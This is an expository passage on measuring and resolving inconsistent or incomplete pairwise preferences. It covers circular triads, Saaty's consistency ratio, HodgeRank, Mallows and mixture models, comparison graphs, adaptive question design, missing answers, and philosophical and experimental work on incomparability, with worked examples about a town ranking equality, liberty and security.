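Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitive preferences in some cases but not in all. His argument relies on the idea that the importance of a difference need not be proportional to its size. This is true of the academic, to whom a $500 difference in salary matters less than one step in title, but a $1,000 difference matters more than two steps.

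Philosophers disagree about whether a stable cycle is a mistake, so a researcher who uses a method that removes every cycle should have a reason to think the cycles it removes are errors.

### Measuring inconsistency

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940 to measure inconsistency by counting circular triads, which are sets of three items whose answers form a cycle. With n items and one answer for every pair, the number of circular triads is

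n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × Σd²,

where d is an item's wins minus its losses, and Σd² is the sum of the squares over all items. Suppose Anna compares five values, and they win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their four comparisons. The differences are 2, 2, 0, −2 and −2, so there are 5 − 16/8 = 3 circular triads. The most there could be is five, and random answers would produce 2.5 on average, so Anna's answers are no more consistent than guesses.

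Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, used this kind of measure with cancer patients and judged one patient too inconsistent because more than 5% of the triads were circular. But a single stray answer can create eighteen circular triads, as in the example of a person ranking twenty values. An alternative is to count the fewest answers one would have to reverse to get a ranking, which is one in that example. Neither count reflects the strength of the preferences.

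Saaty's consistency ratio takes into account the strength of preferences, because it applies to ratio judgements. Suppose a judge says that A is 3 times as important as B, B is 2 times as important as C, and A is only 2 times as important as C. The first two answers imply that A is 6 times as important as C, so the third answer is too low by a factor of 3.

Saaty arranges the ratios in a table and calculates a number, λ, from it (its largest eigenvalue). If the judgements are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of items. Otherwise it is larger. With three items that disagree by a factor k, λ is 1 + k^(1/3) + k^(−1/3). For this judge:

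- λ = 1 + 1.442 + 0.693 = 3.136.
- The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), which is 0.136/2, or 0.068.
- The average index for three-item tables filled with random ratios from the scale is about 0.58.
- The consistency ratio is 0.068/0.58, or about 0.12.

The usual limit is 0.10, so the standard advice would be for the judge to reconsider. One objection is that the limit is arbitrary. It requires answers to be about ten times as consistent as random ones, but nobody has shown that decisions go wrong at that point. The ratio also depends on the average used for random tables, which differs between simulations. With 0.52, another common figure, this judge's ratio would be 0.13. Saaty later suggested a stricter limit of 0.05 for three items.

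The ratio is also a poor guide to cycles. This judge ranks A, B and C without a cycle but still fails the test. If the scale allowed decimals, someone could say that A is 1.2 times as important as B, B 1.2 times as important as C, and C 1.2 times as important as A. Those answers form a cycle, but their ratio is only 0.03.

Other judges fail only because the scale stops at 9. After answers of 7 and 5, even a 9 for the third pair gives a ratio of 0.18. Judges can also pass without becoming more accurate. If the first judge changes her last answer from 2 to 3, her ratio falls to about 0.05, but this doesn't show that 3 is closer to what she thinks.

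### Scores with a cyclic remainder

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2011) introduced HodgeRank, a method that produces scores and measures how much of the data they leave out. Each pair gets a number for how strongly people prefer one item to the other, such as the log-odds. The method then finds the scores whose differences fit these numbers with the smallest sum of squared errors, giving more weight to pairs with more answers. The part of the data that the scores can't fit is the cyclic remainder.

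With three items and the same number of answers for each pair, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds in the direction of the cycle. In the three-value example, these log-odds are 0.85, 0.41 and 0.20, which add up to 1.45, so the cyclic part is 0.48 for each pair. If scores could explain the answers perfectly, the total would be zero, because the differences between scores cancel around a cycle. Subtracting 0.48 from each of the three log-odds leaves the part that scores can explain.

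| Pair | Log-odds | Part explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality over liberty | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Liberty over security | 0.41 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| Security over equality | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Sum of squares | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. If liberty's score is 0, security's is 0.08 and equality's is 0.36. These are close to the Bradley–Terry scores for the same data. But the cyclic part accounts for 0.70 of the 0.92 total squared variation, or about 76%. Using differences in percentages instead of log-odds gives the same order and a cyclic share of 78%, so the result doesn't depend much on this choice.

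Jiang and colleagues conclude that when the remainder is large, the data have no reasonable overall ranking. Reporting that people in this town rank equality first, security second and liberty third would therefore be misleading. Equality does best on average, but we can learn little from the scores about what people would choose between any two values. Jiang and colleagues also treat a pair's order as doubtful if its cyclic part is larger than the gap between the two scores, which is the case for all three pairs here.

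The hundred residents in the previous section would produce the same 76% even though each has a transitive ranking, so the figure doesn't show that anyone is inconsistent. The cyclic share can also be large when the majorities don't form a cycle. If 51% had preferred equality to security, the majority cycle would have disappeared, but 55% of the squared variation would still have been cyclic.

The size of the cyclic part matters as well as its share. If every majority in the cycle were 51%, the share would be 100%, but the town would be almost evenly divided on every pair. In the example, the cyclic part is 0.48, which by itself would produce a substantial 62–38 split on every pair. With a hundred independent answers per pair, the total of 1.45 is about four standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

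The cyclic share is hard to compare between studies with different numbers of items, because even if the numbers for the pairs were pure noise, it would average one third with three items, two thirds with six and nine tenths with twenty. Jiang and colleagues applied their method to Netflix ratings of six films, comparing ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. The cyclic share was only 0.30% to 1.15%, depending on how they turned the ratings into comparisons. Even so, the cyclic part was too large for them to trust the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose scores were very close.

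Asking each question only once also inflates the remainder. If Anna ranks three values consistently and answers each question once, the method codes every preference as 1, including the one between her first and last values. Scores could fit her answers exactly only if that pair had a larger number, so 11% of her squared variation is cyclic even though her answers contain no cycle. The same thing happens with sports results. *Who's Number 1?* (Austin, 2012) applied HodgeRank to 683 American college football games, counting only who won. From its figures, the cyclic share works out to about 52%, although only 122 of the 965 sets of three teams that had all played each other formed a cycle.

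### Asking the person again

Scores with a remainder describe a conflict but don't resolve it. When one person gave all three answers, the researcher can show them to her together and ask what she thinks. Anna may realise that she took "security" to mean protection from crime in one question and a steady income in another. Separating the two meanings might remove the cycle. If she has to choose one value, the researcher can also ask her to pick from all three at once.

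Maas and colleagues combine this approach with automatic corrections. They developed their method to help people with cancer of the larynx choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Patients compared pairs of possible outcomes, one offering a longer life and the other better speech, and answered each question three times. The method keeps every preference that a patient expressed all three times. It then adds the less stable ones, overriding any that would create a cycle.

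Suppose a patient always prefers outcome A to B and C, B to C, and C to D. When comparing D with A or B, she prefers D two times out of three. Her majority choices form a cycle. The smallest correction would reverse only her preference for C over D, but she expressed that preference every time. The method instead reverses the two preferences she expressed less consistently and ranks the outcomes A, B, C, D.

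If the stable preferences form a cycle, the method stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend reconsidering the data. This is sensible, because a patient who repeats a cycle may mean it. Three matching answers are weak evidence of stability, though, since someone who chooses an option 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of choosing it three times in a row.

The automatic corrections can also go wrong. Maas and colleagues give an example with 101 items and eleven answers per pair, in which one item loses 6–5 to 99 others but beats the top item 7–4. Their method gives priority to the more lopsided result, so it ranks this item first. They accept that this looks wrong, but expect such cases to be rare.

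Going back to the person makes most sense when the decision is hers and is important enough to justify the time. The researcher should let her leave her answers as they are, because otherwise she may change one just to look consistent. This approach can't help with old or anonymous data, or with a cycle that comes only from adding up different people's answers.

### Estimating hidden rankings

If the researcher can't ask again, a statistical model can estimate the rankings that might have produced the answers. *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2019) applied such a model to answers from 46 people who listened to pairs of electronic sounds and chose the one that better evoked human movement. Each person judged 30 of the 66 possible pairs, and 37 of the 46 contradicted themselves at least once.

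Their model assumes that every listener has a complete ranking, that these rankings tend to resemble a shared one, and that listeners sometimes make mistakes when they report a preference. The chance of a mistake is the same for every pair in one version of the model, and higher when the two items are similar in another. The model then computes the probability of each ranking, given the answers.

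A simplified calculation shows how this kind of model would interpret Anna's answers. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake, and all six rankings start out equally likely. Given her answers, the three rankings that contradict only one of them each have a probability of 30%, and the three that contradict two each have a probability of about 3%. So under this model, three rankings explain her cycle equally well.

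Information about other people breaks the tie. If the model starts from the hundred rankings in the previous section, it gives a probability of 40% to equality, liberty, security; 35% to security, equality, liberty; and 23% to liberty, security, equality. Her own answers fit all three equally well, so the first comes out ahead only because more of her neighbours hold it. The model assumes that she has a ranking, so it can't show that her preferences are cyclical. It is most useful when people gave few answers and there is good reason to think their contradictions are slips.

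A mixture of orderings allows for more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted such a mixture to the choices of seven language models comparing jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The mixture treats each answer as a choice based on one of several sets of Bradley–Terry scores, picked at random, and allows for some answers to be pure guesses. They report that it predicted held-out answers better than a single set of scores did.

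The extra orderings don't necessarily represent different values. For one language model, the mixture used the equivalent of nearly five orderings to explain comparisons of city populations, which have only one correct order. Another language model's choices in the moral dilemmas were more inconsistent than a single noisy ordering should produce, but the mixture still gave almost all its weight to one ordering.

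The mixture also draws a new ordering for every answer, so it uses only the total for each pair and ignores which answers were given together. The totals may contain enough information to separate the orderings when there are fifty items and 1,225 pairs, but they don't when there are only three values, as in the town. A mixture is therefore most convincing when the researcher has kept each person's answers together, or has other evidence that rankings differ between people or occasions.

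### Keeping the cycle

If a cycle is stable and the person stands by it, the most accurate model may include it. Maas and colleagues point to several theories of choice that allow cycles, including one of Tversky's in which people compare options one feature at a time. A rule of this kind describes the academic exactly. She goes by salary if the difference is more than $500, and otherwise by title. This explanation is simpler than assuming that she has a ranking and keeps making mistakes, and it predicts what she would do with a fourth job offer.

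A statistical model can include a cycle by giving each item two extra numbers, x and y, as well as a score s:

log-odds of A over B = sA − sB + (xA·yB − xB·yA).

The part in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once, which differences between scores can't do. In the three-value example, if we treat x and y as positions on a map and space equality, liberty and security evenly around a circle with a radius of about 0.75, the extra term adds 0.48 to each step of the cycle. Combined with the HodgeRank scores, it reproduces the 70%, 60% and 55% exactly. But with only three pairs, the model can fit any result, so the good fit is no evidence that it is right. With more items, the researcher can leave out some pairs and check whether the model predicts them.

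Keeping the cycle is appropriate when the aim is to predict or describe choices between pairs. The full model correctly predicts that 55% of the town would choose security over equality, while the HodgeRank scores alone predict 43%. But a council deciding which value to put first would need a way to break the cycle, such as a lottery or Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ordering that contradicts the fewest individual answers.

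## What can be inferred about pairs nobody compared?

Three values make three pairs, so the town's survey could cover them all. Twenty values make 190 pairs, and most surveys leave some out, so the researcher has to estimate the missing results from the pairs people did compare. The values' scores can be used to predict the result for any pair. The reliability of a prediction depends on how the compared pairs connect the values and how much of the prediction comes from the model.

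### The comparison graph

A comparison graph has a point for each item and a line for each pair that people have compared. The town's graph is a triangle. Suppose the researcher adds tradition and loyalty but asks people to compare them only with each other, and 60% prefer tradition. The graph now has two unconnected parts. Tradition's score must be 0.41 above loyalty's, but the answers don't determine either score relative to equality's. Adding 5 to both tradition's and loyalty's scores leaves the predictions for every compared pair unchanged, but it turns a predicted 50–50 split between tradition and equality into more than 99% for tradition. The researcher could fix this by asking people to compare an item from one part with an item from the other, but not by asking more people the same questions.

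In *On optimal completions of incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2010), Bozóki, Fülöp and Rónyai prove that two standard methods for ratio judgements have a unique best solution if and only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Linking twenty values this way takes at least nineteen comparisons. With exactly nineteen, only one chain links any two values, so least-squares scores reproduce every answer exactly and can't reveal any inconsistency.

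Errors also add up along a chain. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) gives the rule for least-squares scores when every comparison has an independent error with variance σ². The variance of the estimated gap between two items is σ²R, where R is what the electrical resistance between them would be if every line in the graph were a wire with a resistance of 1. Along a single chain, R is the number of comparisons, so the gap between items nine steps apart has three times the standard error of a direct comparison. Extra routes between two items lower R. In the town's triangle, R between equality and liberty is 2/3, because the route through security adds information to the direct comparison.

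### Adding tradition to the example

Suppose the researcher leaves out loyalty and asks the hundred residents whether equality or tradition matters more. Eighty choose equality. Nobody compares tradition with liberty or security.

The least-squares scores for the first three values were 0.363 for equality, 0.079 for security and 0 for liberty. The log-odds of an 80–20 split are ln(80/20), or 1.386. Only one line leads to tradition, so its score can fit that result exactly:

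- Tradition's score is 0.363 − 1.386 = −1.023.
- Liberty is 1.023 above tradition, which predicts that 74% prefer liberty.
- Security is 1.102 above tradition, which predicts that 75% prefer security.

If the residents were a random sample from a larger town and all their answers were independent, the usual 95% interval for liberty over tradition would run from roughly 60% to 84%. But this interval covers only sampling error. Its calculation also depends on scores describing the town well, and the cycle has already shown that they don't.

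Suppose only that each resident has a transitive ranking. Of the 100 residents, 30 put liberty above equality and 80 put equality above tradition. At least 30 + 80 − 100 = 10 hold both preferences and must therefore put liberty above tradition. A resident has to put tradition above liberty only if she puts tradition above equality and equality above liberty. Twenty residents hold the first of these preferences and 70 hold the second, but the two groups need not overlap, so everyone may prefer liberty to tradition. The share who do could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

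By the same reasoning, at least 55 + 80 − 100 = 35% of people put security above tradition. The share could be as high as 100%, because the 20% who put tradition above equality need not overlap with the 45% who put equality above security.

Populations at both ends of these ranges exist. The table takes the hundred transitive residents from earlier and adds tradition to their rankings in two ways. (E, L, S and T stand for equality, liberty, security and tradition.)

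| People | Tradition as high as possible | Tradition as low as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | E, T, L, S | E, L, S, T |
| 30 | S, E, T, L | S, E, L, T |
| 20 | T, L, S, E | L, S, T, E |
| 5 | E, T, S, L | E, S, L, T |
| 5 | L, E, T, S | L, E, S, T |
| 5 | S, L, E, T | S, L, E, T |

Both populations would produce exactly the four survey results, but 90% of the first prefer tradition to liberty and nobody in the second does. The 74% therefore comes mostly from the model's assumptions. The first population may seem far-fetched, because nearly everyone in it who ranks equality above tradition must rank tradition immediately below equality. That doubt comes from what we know about people, not from the survey.

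A stronger assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, would narrow the range. If it held for equality, liberty and tradition, between 50% and 80% would have to prefer liberty to tradition. If it held for security, equality and tradition, at least 80% would have to prefer security to tradition, but the model gives 75%. However, the town's first three results already violate this assumption, so there is little reason to rely on it for the fourth value.

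Keeping each person's answers together helps more. Suppose that, of 100 residents, 24 put liberty above equality and equality above tradition, while 14 put tradition above equality and equality above liberty. The possible range for the share who prefer liberty to tradition then shrinks to between 24% and 86%. The other 62 residents put equality either above both values or below both, so transitivity doesn't determine which of the two they prefer.

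The shape of the model's curve matters much less than the decision to use scores at all. Scioni (2013), in *Multivariate Preference Models for Scoring or Ranking Units*, compares the formulas that five models use to predict an unasked pair from a shared third item. Let p be the share preferring the first item to the shared one, and q the share preferring the shared one to the second. The Bradley–Terry formula is

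pq/(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

For liberty, equality and tradition, p is 0.30 and q is 0.80, which gives 63%. This is below 74% because the calculation leaves out the route through security. The other four models give between 60% and 68%. The models differ more when majorities are lopsided. If p and q are both 0.90, Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%, while a model that allows for more extreme impressions predicts 95%.

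### Filling gaps in ratio judgements

Ratio judgements raise the same problem for a single person. Suppose the judge in the earlier example was comparing equality, liberty and security. She said equality was 3 times as important as liberty, liberty 2 times as important as security, and equality only 2 times as important as security. She then adds that equality is 4 times as important as tradition, but leaves the cell for liberty against tradition empty.

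Two chains of comparisons lead from liberty to tradition. The one through equality implies a ratio of 1/3 × 4, or 1.33. The one through security and then equality implies 2 × 1/2 × 4, or 4. In 1987, the decision researcher Patrick Harker proposed two ways of handling missing comparisons. The first takes the geometric mean of all the chains, here 2.3. This gives the longer chain as much weight as the shorter one, although the longer chain includes more judgments that could be wrong.

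Harker's second method estimates the weights without first estimating the missing judgement. In Saaty's method, an item's weight is proportional to the sum of the judgements in its row, each multiplied by the weight of the item it is compared with. Harker replaces a missing judgement with the ratio of the two unknown weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying this by wⱼ leaves wᵢ, so each gap adds the item's own weight to the sum once more. The researcher therefore puts 0 in each empty cell and adds 1 to the diagonal entry in the same row. For this judge, the method gives liberty 2.2 times the weight of tradition.

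Bozóki and his co-authors study a third approach, which fills the gaps with whatever numbers make the whole table least inconsistent by Saaty's measure. Here it puts 1.9 in the empty cell, as does least squares on the logarithms of the ratios. According to *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026), the two methods always fill a connected table of up to four items identically, but can differ with five. The difference is small in the paper's example, where one method fills the missing cell with 0.171 and the other with 0.180.

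Filling the gaps to minimise inconsistency means assuming that the judge would have been as consistent as her other answers allow. The completed table will therefore usually be more consistent than one she had filled in herself, so the standard limit of 0.10 for the consistency ratio is too lenient. Csató and Bozóki describe how to adjust it.

They also show that these methods can override a stated preference even when the preferences contain no cycle. In one example, a judge compares eleven pairs among seven items, always with the same strength of preference. Least squares ranks the first item below the second, although she preferred the first. In another, with eight items, the eigenvalue method makes a similar reversal when every preference has a ratio of 3, but not when every ratio is 4. For such tables, they recommend a different way of filling the gaps, which makes the most inconsistent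 set of three items as consistent as possible, then the next most inconsistent, and so on. This method never reverses a stated preference in a connected table without cycles.

### Averaging over spanning trees

A spanning tree is a set of comparisons that links all the items with none to spare. The town's graph has three, each of which keeps the comparison between equality and tradition and drops one side of the triangle. Each tree contains just one chain from liberty to tradition, so it makes one prediction:

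| Comparison left out | Chain from liberty to tradition | Predicted share for liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty–security | Through equality | 63% |
| Security–equality | Through equality | 63% |
| Equality–liberty | Through security and equality | 88% |

Averaging the log-odds of these three predictions gives 74%, as before. Csató and Bozóki report a proof that averaging over all spanning trees always gives the same result as least squares when the table is connected. The short chain appears in two of the three trees, so it counts twice as much as the long one. Harker's first method does not ensure this weighting.

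Greco, Siraj and Lundy, in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, prefer to keep each tree's predictions separate and report how often each item wins. Large problems have too many trees to list, so they use a random walk on the graph to draw trees with equal probability. Estimating a share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 16,641 draws. The method works on incomplete tables without change.

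In one example, parents compare three schools on six criteria and also compare the criteria with each other. The standard calculation puts school B ahead of school A, by 0.38 to 0.37. Across all 944,784 combinations of trees, A beats B in 51%, and school C comes last in 80%. These percentages show clearly that the choice between A and B is open and that C can be ruled out, which the three scores alone do not.

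Their reading of each tree as a separate mindset of the respondent is harder to accept. A tree is a subset of her answers, and she may never have thought in a way that fits it. Their 51% doesn't measure how often she would choose A or how many people would. In the town, all three trees favour liberty over tradition, so the method would give a probability of 100%, even though the survey is compatible with 10%. If the comparisons form a single tree, the method gives certainty about every pair except exact ties, even though a single tree has the fewest comparisons that can connect all the values.

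### Which pair to ask next

The resistance rule shows how much a further question would help. R between liberty and tradition is currently 1 + 2/3, or 1.67. If a hundred more people compared equality with tradition, R would fall to 1.17. If they compared security with tradition instead, it would fall to 1, and if they compared liberty with tradition directly, it would fall to 0.63. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that when nobody has compared a pair, comparing it directly always improves the estimate of its gap more than comparing any other uncompared pair.

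To rank all the items, the researcher has to spread the questions across them. The simplest design picks pairs at random, but a respondent who answers few questions may never see some of the items. If Anna answers 40 pairs picked at random from the 190 among twenty values, there is about a one-in-six chance that some value never appears. Giving each person a different random set avoids this for the population but not for each individual. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek cite evidence that the best fixed designs give every item about the same number of comparisons and keep all the chains of comparisons linking items short. Szádoczki and Bozóki, in *Optimal sequences for pairwise comparisons*, work out the best order of questions for small sets of items, which is useful when a respondent may stop at any point.

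Adaptive designs use the answers so far to choose the next question. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek propose one for finding the best item when the rest of the ranking doesn't matter. The person first makes enough comparisons to connect the graph, then repeatedly compares the current leader with the highest-ranked item she hasn't yet compared it with. Recalculating the scores after each answer can change the leader.

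In simulations with fifteen items and ratio judgements, this method found the best item nearly as often with 45 comparisons as with all 105.

| Error in the judgements | 30 comparisons, random | 30 comparisons, adaptive | 45 comparisons, adaptive | All 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Medium | 61% | 68% | 75% | 76% |
| High | 44% | 56% | 65% | 68% |

An updated version of Harker's rule for choosing questions did about as well. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also tested a rule that stops the questions once the estimated chance of picking an item more than 5% worse than the best is 10% or less. This rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra questions, which were capped at 30 for fifteen items and 22 for eleven. Of the runs it stopped, at most 9.5% had picked an item more than 5% worse than the best. That figure rose to about 17% in the noisiest simulations when the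 researchers assumed too little error in the judgements.

These simulated judges all had a fixed set of true scores and made random errors around them, which suited the method. Given the town's answers, the method would rank equality first. Residents have already compared equality with every other value, so a simpler rule that Calvo Pascual and Mazurek discuss would stop the questions there, even though 55% of the town prefer security to equality.

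### When the answers shift or the model is wrong

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how well active learning works when respondents don't suit it. Active learning is the machine-learning term for choosing each question based on earlier answers. As in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, the aim is to learn how much weight a person gives each feature of a case. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who answered up to fifty questions, and measured how well the fitted weights predicted a thousand other choices.

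One study compared random questions with two active methods. One method selects the pair that the current model predicts is closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many possible sets of weights and selects the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about which set is right.

In the first test, the simulated people changed their weights once, after about ten, twenty or thirty questions. Some began to consider only one feature, some began to consider more, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning within ten or twenty questions. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to learn about weights the person no longer had.

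In the second test, the researcher fitted the wrong model. It added up weighted features, but some simulated people followed if-then rules, some let the importance of one feature depend on another, and some used features the researcher hadn't recorded. Active learning still beat random questioning when the mismatch was small, but its advantage disappeared as the mismatch grew. For people who followed if-then rules about a few features, it did about as well as random questioning or slightly worse.

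The third test separated two kinds of variation in people's answers. When people had fixed weights but made errors in applying them, the Bayesian method outperformed random questions even with a lot of error. When people drew slightly different weights for every question, neither active method had an advantage in most simulations. The second group resembles the adviser who picks the nearest room. A researcher therefore needs some idea of why answers vary before deciding how to choose the questions.

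All of this comes from simulated people, and preferences can be unstable in ways other than a single sudden change. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight if the researcher expects early answers to be unreliable. It is also sensible to include some random pairs and check whether the model predicts the answers, since an adaptive method may never ask the questions that would expose its mistakes.

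### When people skip pairs for a reason

So far, the researcher has decided which pairs to leave out. Respondents also leave gaps of their own. Scioni lists six sources of missing answers, following work by Dittrich and colleagues:

- the researcher's design omits the pair;
- the respondent gets tired and stops;
- the researcher stops a respondent who isn't taking the task seriously;
- the respondent doesn't know enough about the items;
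- the respondent can't choose between them;
- the respondent has a preference but expects others to disapprove of it.

If the researcher fixed the design in advance, gaps in it lose information but do no other harm. An adaptive method leaves gaps that depend on earlier answers, but those answers are in the data, so an analysis can allow for this if it uses all of them and has the right model. The last two reasons are more serious, because whether the answer is missing depends on what it would have been. Scioni classes lack of knowledge as less of a problem, but this seems safe only if the researcher has measured what people know.

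Suppose instead that only sixty of the hundred residents answer the question about equality and tradition, and 48 of them choose equality. That is still 80% of those who answered. But if the other forty all prefer tradition and would rather not admit it, only 48% of the town prefers equality. If they all prefer equality, the figure is 88%. Any prediction about liberty and tradition that starts from the 80% is uncertain for the same reason.

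Weighting can correct some gaps of this kind. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) apply it to purchases from an online wine retailer. They count a customer as preferring a wine she bought to one she didn't, but she may never have come across the second wine. As a result, popular wines appear in too many comparisons and obscure ones in too few. To correct for this, they estimate the chance that each wine is available for comparison and weight each comparison by one divided by the product of the two wines' chances. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.05, so the comparison counts twenty times. Their full model recommended wines better than a popularity benchmark, but that doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

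The same idea applies to the sixty answers about tradition. Suppose the town has fifty residents under age fifty and fifty older ones. Of the younger residents, 45 answer and 40 choose equality, while only 15 of the older residents answer and 8 choose equality. Each younger resident's answer then counts for 50/45 residents and each older resident's for 50/15, and the estimated share for equality falls from 80% to 71%. The correction is right if the older residents who skipped the question would have answered like those who didn't. If they skipped it because they prefer tradition and expect disapproval, 71% is still too high, and weighting by age can't show by how much.

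## What if someone has no preference between two values?

A researcher asks Anna whether equality or liberty matters more, and she says she can't decide. She could mean any of the following:

- She finds the two equally important, which is indifference.
- She doesn't know enough, perhaps about what "liberty" would cover, and would have a preference if she did.
- She has strong reasons on both sides and hasn't worked out how to weigh them. More thought might settle this conflict.
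- She has thought it through and believes that neither value matters more and that they don't matter equally either. In that case she thinks they are incomparable.

The researcher should respond differently in each case. If Anna is indifferent, the researcher can toss a coin for her. If she lacks information, the researcher can supply it, and if she is conflicted, she may need time. But if the values are incomparable, neither information nor time will produce a preference, and the researcher should record that she has none.

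### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have a test for telling incomparability from indifference. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains it with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. Suppose he has no preference, and then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. He would probably still have no preference. The argument runs as follows:

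1. The student doesn't prefer fighting to staying, or staying to fighting.
2. He prefers the improved version of fighting to the original version.
3. He doesn't prefer the improved version of fighting to staying.
4. If he were indifferent between fighting and staying, he would prefer the improved version of fighting to staying.

He therefore isn't indifferent. The fourth premise comes from transitivity and fits ordinary cases of indifference well. For example, someone who doesn't care which of two £10 notes she gets will prefer one of them if it comes with an extra penny.

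The third premise is the easiest to get wrong in practice, because people ignore improvements they don't notice. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a person may be unmoved by the extra grain without finding the two cups incomparable. Wang therefore stipulates that the student clearly understands the improvement. A researcher running the test should use an improvement that the person definitely wants on its own.

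### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or uncertainty

Philosophers also make the argument with "better than" in place of "prefers", but they disagree about what that version shows. Joseph Raz accepts it and holds that if neither option is better and they aren't equally good, they are incomparable, and reason doesn't determine which to choose.

Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation parity. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, but they don't seem equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't clearly beat Michelangelo. A terrible composer is plainly less creative than Michelangelo, so those two are comparable, and a long series of small improvements would turn the terrible composer into Mozart. Chang argues that a small improvement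 can't make two comparable people incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. The weak point is the step from each improvement to the whole series, because changes that seem too small to matter can add up, as when removing grains of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap.

John Broome explains this by arguing that "better than" is vague, like "bald". There may be no fact about whether fighting is better than staying, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, the first premise, that neither option is better, isn't strictly true, because it is indeterminate whether one is better.

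One option may also be better even though the student doesn't know which. Wang describes this as a minority view and rejects it because the choice would seem hard even if the student could predict every consequence. This doesn't rule the view out, since the student could know all the consequences and still be unsure how much each one matters. A better objection is that if he thought the options had exactly the same expected value, a small improvement to one would give him a reason to choose it. If he still has no preference after the improvement, he isn't simply treating the choice as a 50–50 bet on which option is better.

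A survey can't easily distinguish these four accounts, because under all of them a person may stay undecided even after one option is slightly improved. An experiment can more easily distinguish each of them from indifference.

### Paying to put off a choice

If Anna would be equally happy with either of two items, she has no reason to pay to delay her choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea in an experiment with lotteries, where people could postpone committing at a small cost. They concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Indifference is unlikely to explain why someone would pay to wait, but people might do so because they like to keep their options open or expect to know more later, rather than because their preferences are incomplete.

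*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with five headsets of similar price but different features. People saw all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every set, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person saw one of the sets again and had to choose from it, and one person in four won the headset they chose. In the second experiment, a winner who had deferred lost 50p of an £8 payment, while one who had chosen and then switched lost £6, so people who expected to change their minds had a financial reason to defer.

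In the first experiment, people could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get information. In the second, they learned nothing new, so lack of information is a less likely reason for deferring. People in the first experiment were also asked, after each choice between two headsets, whether they had found them equally good, but they were not rewarded for saying so.

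People who could defer generally made more consistent choices than people who couldn't. Some of this is expected, since people who skip the hardest questions have fewer chances to contradict themselves. But the difference also suggests that many contradictions in forced-choice data come from questions people would rather not have answered. For most people who deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than one with a complete ranking. The forced group also seemed to become more consistent during the experiment, so some of the indecision was probably conflict that people could resolve by thinking.

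### Choosing to randomise

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, gave people a series of choices between a lottery with known chances and a bet with unknown chances. Both paid the same two amounts. People could also leave the choice to a random device. The test is similar to the small-improvement argument. Someone who is indifferent between the bet and a lottery with a 50% chance of winning should prefer a lottery with a 55% chance to the bet. If she would leave the choice to the device in both cases, she isn't simply indifferent.

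*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports that about half of its participants made choices that conflict with complete preferences, given a standard assumption about how people respond to mixtures of bets and guaranteed outcomes. According to the paper, the pattern can't be explained by mistakes or by intransitive indifference, which arises when differences are too small to notice, such as one extra grain of sugar.

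A person with complete preferences might still want to randomise as a way of hedging. If she doesn't know the proportion of red and black balls in an urn, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives her a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportion is. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) devised a procedure that identifies which choices are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences. Many choices were not, and the researchers conclude that people randomise because they are indifferent, want to hedge or have incomplete preferences.

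### Reporting indecision directly

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided random devices and offered "indifferent" and "don't know" as separate answers. More than 1,300 people compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate her preferences, predicted her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that predicted choice. She therefore had a reason to skip any question where her answer would mislead them.

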